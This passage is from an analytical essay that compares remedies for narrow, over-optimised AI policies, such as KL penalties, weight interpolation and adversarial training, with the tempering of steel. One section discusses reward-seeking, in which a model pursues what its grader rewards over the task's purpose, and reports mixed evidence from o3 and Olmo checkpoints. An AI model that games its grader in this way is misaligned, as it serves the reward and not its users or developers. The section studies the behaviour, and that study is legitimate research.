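Developers often try to limit the damage while training is still going on. The usual method in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty from the reward, in proportion to how far the policy has moved. If r(x) is the reward for output x, Q the original policy and P the new one, training then maximises

E[r(x)] − βD(P‖Q),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best on this combined objective is

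P(x) = Q(x)exp[r(x)/β]/Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by drawing a diagram 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 20%. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 0.5, the best policy uses algebra 72.5% of the time and a diagram 24.2%, and goes wrong 3.3% of the time. Algebra is still exactly three times as common as the diagram, but the penalty also leaves the 3.3% of errors, which training without it would try to eliminate.

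Dang and colleagues proved a version of this for a policy that chooses among several equally good options and one bad one. The penalty keeps the good options in their original proportions, whereas a policy trained without it ends up using just one of them. Which one depends on chance, because an option that happens to earn a reward early becomes more likely, so the policy tries it more often and training reinforces it again.

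The same proof shows that the KL penalty can preserve the variety among good options but can't raise it above its starting level. A model that imitation has already narrowed will therefore stay narrow, however strong the penalty. This makes the penalty more like a gentler quench than like tempering, because it prevents some damage but doesn't repair damage already done.

Early stopping resembles interrupting a quench, which leaves part of the austenite untransformed. The developer gives up whatever the rest of the training would have gained. In Dang and colleagues' runs, the checkpoints that did best over many attempts did worse than later ones on a single attempt. In Jin and colleagues' card game, stopping when performance under the changed rule peaked would have meant giving up most of the improvement under the training rule.

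Interpolation usually did better than either approach in the image experiments. Wortsman and colleagues tried stopping fine-tuning at different points, changing the learning rate and penalising the distance between the new weights and the old, but none of these matched the best results from interpolation. The only other method that did was a running average of the weights over the whole of fine-tuning, which also mixes a model with earlier versions of itself.

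### Remedies that add information

Tempering adds only heat, whereas most of the stronger remedies for narrow policies add examples, rewards or attacks that the earlier training lacked. We can therefore learn little from their success about whether a policy can be tempered.

Reinforcement learning after imitation is one possible counterpart to tempering. Jin and colleagues found that it mostly recovered the performance lost during later imitation training. Dang and colleagues found that it did not restore variety in the model's solutions, and that success over many attempts could keep falling. Both findings can hold because Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on shifted tasks, and a policy could improve there while still producing few different solutions to familiar tasks, which is what Dang and colleagues measured.

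The two treatments also work better together. Dang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the mixed model more steadily, and with less data, than it improved the final imitation checkpoint, which produced too narrow a range of solutions to learn much from its own attempts. Starting from the mixed model also gave better results than starting from the earlier checkpoint that scored best when allowed four attempts.

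There is some reason to expect a cost from remedial reinforcement learning. In biology, the replicator equation describes how competing types spread through a population:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

For a policy, pᵢ can stand for the share of attempts that use strategy i, fᵢ for how well that strategy does, and f̄ for the average over all attempts. If a policy makes equal use of three strategies that succeed 90%, 60% and 0% of the time, the average is 50%, so the second strategy's share grows. Once the shares reach 60%, 30% and 10%, the average is 72%, and the second strategy's share starts to shrink even though it still succeeds 60% of the time.

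*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation of this general form for reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and likewise concludes that training can discourage a correct strategy that is less general than the alternatives. This matters for tolerance only if some unusual problem needs the lost strategy, which can't be determined from the equation.

Adversarial training trades one property for another, much as ordinary tempering does. The TRADES method, for example, lowered the ordinary accuracy of Yang and colleagues' photograph classifier somewhat but raised its accuracy under attack by far more. But the developer has to decide which attacks to train against, and the protection may not extend much beyond them, as KataGo's developers found with ring-shaped groups. A toolmaker tempering a chisel doesn't choose which blows it will withstand, though how much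 tempering helps depends on how sharp the chisel's flaws are.

Broader training data makes a policy's performance depend less on a correct forecast of the conditions it will face. The nearest equivalent in steelmaking is a change of alloy rather than tempering, because the developer changes what goes into the policy, not how it is treated afterwards. That difference gives a developer who already has the data little reason not to use it.

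### What breadth may strengthen

Varied training may have a drawback that ordinary accuracy scores would not show. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many environments. One of these is reward-seeking, in which a model infers what its grader will reward and pursues that, regardless of the task's purpose.

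Breadth could have this effect because more varied training gives strategies that work on every kind of task a larger advantage over skills that work on only one. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 practice attempts. With 10 kinds of task, each kind gets 10,000 attempts, which may be enough for a model to learn the particular skills it requires. With 1,000 kinds, each gets only 100. A strategy that works on every kind is reinforced by all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

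Training on a wider range of graded tasks also strengthens useful general habits, such as checking a calculation, so breadth isn't harmful in itself. But reward-seeking can be mistaken for tolerance. A model that is good at pleasing graders may do well on an unfamiliar test because that test also has a grader. It would fail where earning the reward doesn't serve the task's purpose, and adding more kinds of graded tasks might not expose this weakness.

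Evidence that reinforcement learning produces such models is mixed. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each one, through invented documents, that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Neither experiment compared narrow training with varied training, so neither tests the prediction about breadth.

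### Tempering feature by feature

The table compares eight features of tempering with the remedies above. "Matched" means at least one remedy has the feature as stated, and "partly matched" means a remedy has it only in some cases or resembles it only in outcome.

| Feature of tempering | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It needs no new data or target | Matched | Interpolation uses no new examples and no new scoring rule, although it needs a saved copy of the original model |
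| Warm steel moves towards equilibrium by itself | Unmatched | A stored policy stays as it is, and no internal force pulls it back towards tolerance |
| Time and temperature set the result, by curves that hold for every part made of the same steel | Unmatched | The effect of a given α depends on the model, the task and the fine-tuning settings |
| Hardness usually falls as toughness rises | Partly matched | Last-layer mixing, a higher sampling temperature and adversarial training make this exchange, but mixing every layer often improves both |
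| Some settings embrittle | Partly matched | Some mixtures do worse than both of their ingredients, for a different reason |
| Some alloys harden again at higher temperatures | Partly matched | Some mixtures outperform both ingredients, but no new structure forms |
| Reheating to austenite resets the structure | Partly matched | Loading the saved original undoes fine-tuning, but a developer can't recover it from the fine-tuned model alone |
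| Standard tests on samples measure both properties | Partly matched | Benchmarks measure performance on familiar inputs, but tolerance needs a separate test for each kind of change |

The movement towards equilibrium is the more important of the two unmatched features. Bhadeshia describes tempering as an approach to equilibrium that heat makes possible, and the toolmaker doesn't have to steer it. A strongly optimised policy is already near the bottom of its training loss, so it has no similar tendency to change on its own. In interpolation, the direction of change comes from the saved copy, which is separate from the fine-tuned model.

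The lack of general curves is more of a practical nuisance. A metallurgist can use Hollomon and Jaffe's formula to calculate how much longer to heat a steel at a lower temperature, and the answer applies to the next bar from the same batch. For policies, even two runs that look alike can need separate measurements. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned networks at two learning rates, one ten times the other, and the results differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted images. Someone looking only at the ImageNet scores would have expected both networks to need the same treatment.

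Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 as a default when the developer knows nothing about the inputs to come, and Dang and colleagues also found that equal parts worked reasonably well on every dataset they tried. But for one network trained on a different collection of pictures, the reported setting is α = 0.8, which gained 2.2 points on shifted images and stayed within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. Steel has similar exceptions, since steels that contain silicon or aluminium temper on a different schedule. A steelmaker can list the composition on a label, but it's not clear which properties of a policy a developer would need to report.

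Policies are easier to test than steel in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of tests on an exact copy of the policy, while a steelmaker has to break samples and trust that the part in service matches them. Choosing the tests is harder for policies. Steel has only a few standard measures, such as fracture toughness and Charpy energy, and although these can give conflicting results for very strong steels, they were all designed around the way metal breaks.

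Toolmakers can also temper unevenly, and some bladesmiths heat only the spine of a knife to keep the edge hard. Developers can similarly treat parts of a network differently. Jin and colleagues restored the earlier directions in some of Llama's layers and left the others alone. Matena and Raffel merge several models into one, weighting each parameter by its importance to each model. All of these methods still depend on having the other versions available.

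### When a mixture beats both ingredients

Tempering does not always trade strength for toughness. Mild tempering made quenched 300-M steel both tougher and stronger, and secondary hardening gives AerMet 100 its best combination of strength and toughness. A treatment that improves an AI policy without a trade-off can therefore have the same outcome as tempering, so the comparison should focus on the cause.

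A network with a single parameter θ shows how mixing can reduce the loss on both photographs and sketches. Suppose the loss is (θ − 0.6)² on new photographs and (θ − 0.4)² on sketches. The original network has θ = 0. Fine-tuning on a small, slightly misleading sample of photographs moves θ past 0.6 to 1.

| Network | θ | Loss on photographs | Loss on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
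| Fine-tuned | 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A setting between the two ends was better on both abilities, although comparing only the ends suggests a trade-off between them. Wortsman and colleagues mention a conjecture by Neyshabur and colleagues that interpolation lands closer to the centre of a region of low error. They add that the region's exact shape, and the link between errors on familiar and shifted inputs, remain open questions.

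If the model had only one parameter, fine-tuning would have passed through 0.5 on its way to 1, and early stopping would have worked as well as mixing. Real networks have millions of parameters, so training can reach its end point indirectly and may never pass through the midpoint between start and finish. That would explain why mixing did better than early stopping for CLIP. It also fits the suspicion that mixing adds little when the path is nearly straight, as it seems to be in reinforcement learning.

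Tempering improves steel by forming new structure, such as fine carbides, whereas nothing new forms in a mixture. The better setting was available from the start, but fine-tuning did not reach it. This weakens the case that high performance in a policy requires low tolerance, because some of the apparent trade-off came from a poor choice of parameters.

### When a mixture is worse than both

Mixing can also go badly wrong between two models that both work. The tiny network from the discussion of sharp minima, which multiplies its input by a and then by b, is enough to show this. Both a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 return the input unchanged, as they should. If α is the share of the second network, the mixture multiplies its input by

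(1 + 9α)(1 − 0.9α).

| Share of the second network | The mixture multiplies its input by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 3.03 |
| 0.75 | 2.52 |
| 1 | 1 |

The two networks behave identically, but their weights are scaled differently, so averaging the weights produces a network that behaves differently from both. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging two large networks trained from separate random starting points produced a network no more accurate than guessing.

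This somewhat resembles tempered martensite embrittlement, in which steel loses toughness when tempered in a middle range of temperatures and regains it above that range. In both cases, someone who tested only mild and strong settings would miss the problem. But embrittled steel is still strong, and the dip in ordinary 300-M was small. The failed mixture performs badly even on familiar inputs, so it is closer to useless than to brittle. The causes are also unrelated. The steel weakens because a brittle compound forms in it, while the mixture fails because two sets of parameters are mismatched.

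A model and its own fine-tuned copy are normally close enough to avoid this. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy at every mixing proportion α was at least as high as the weighted average of the two models' accuracies. I'm less confident about a policy that had trained for so long, or on such a different task, that little of the original arrangement was left, and a heavily over-optimised policy might be roughly like that. A developer can at least check with little work, because each new value of α needs only another round of tests on models that already exist. Looking for an embrittlement range in steel means tempering and breaking new samples at each temperature.
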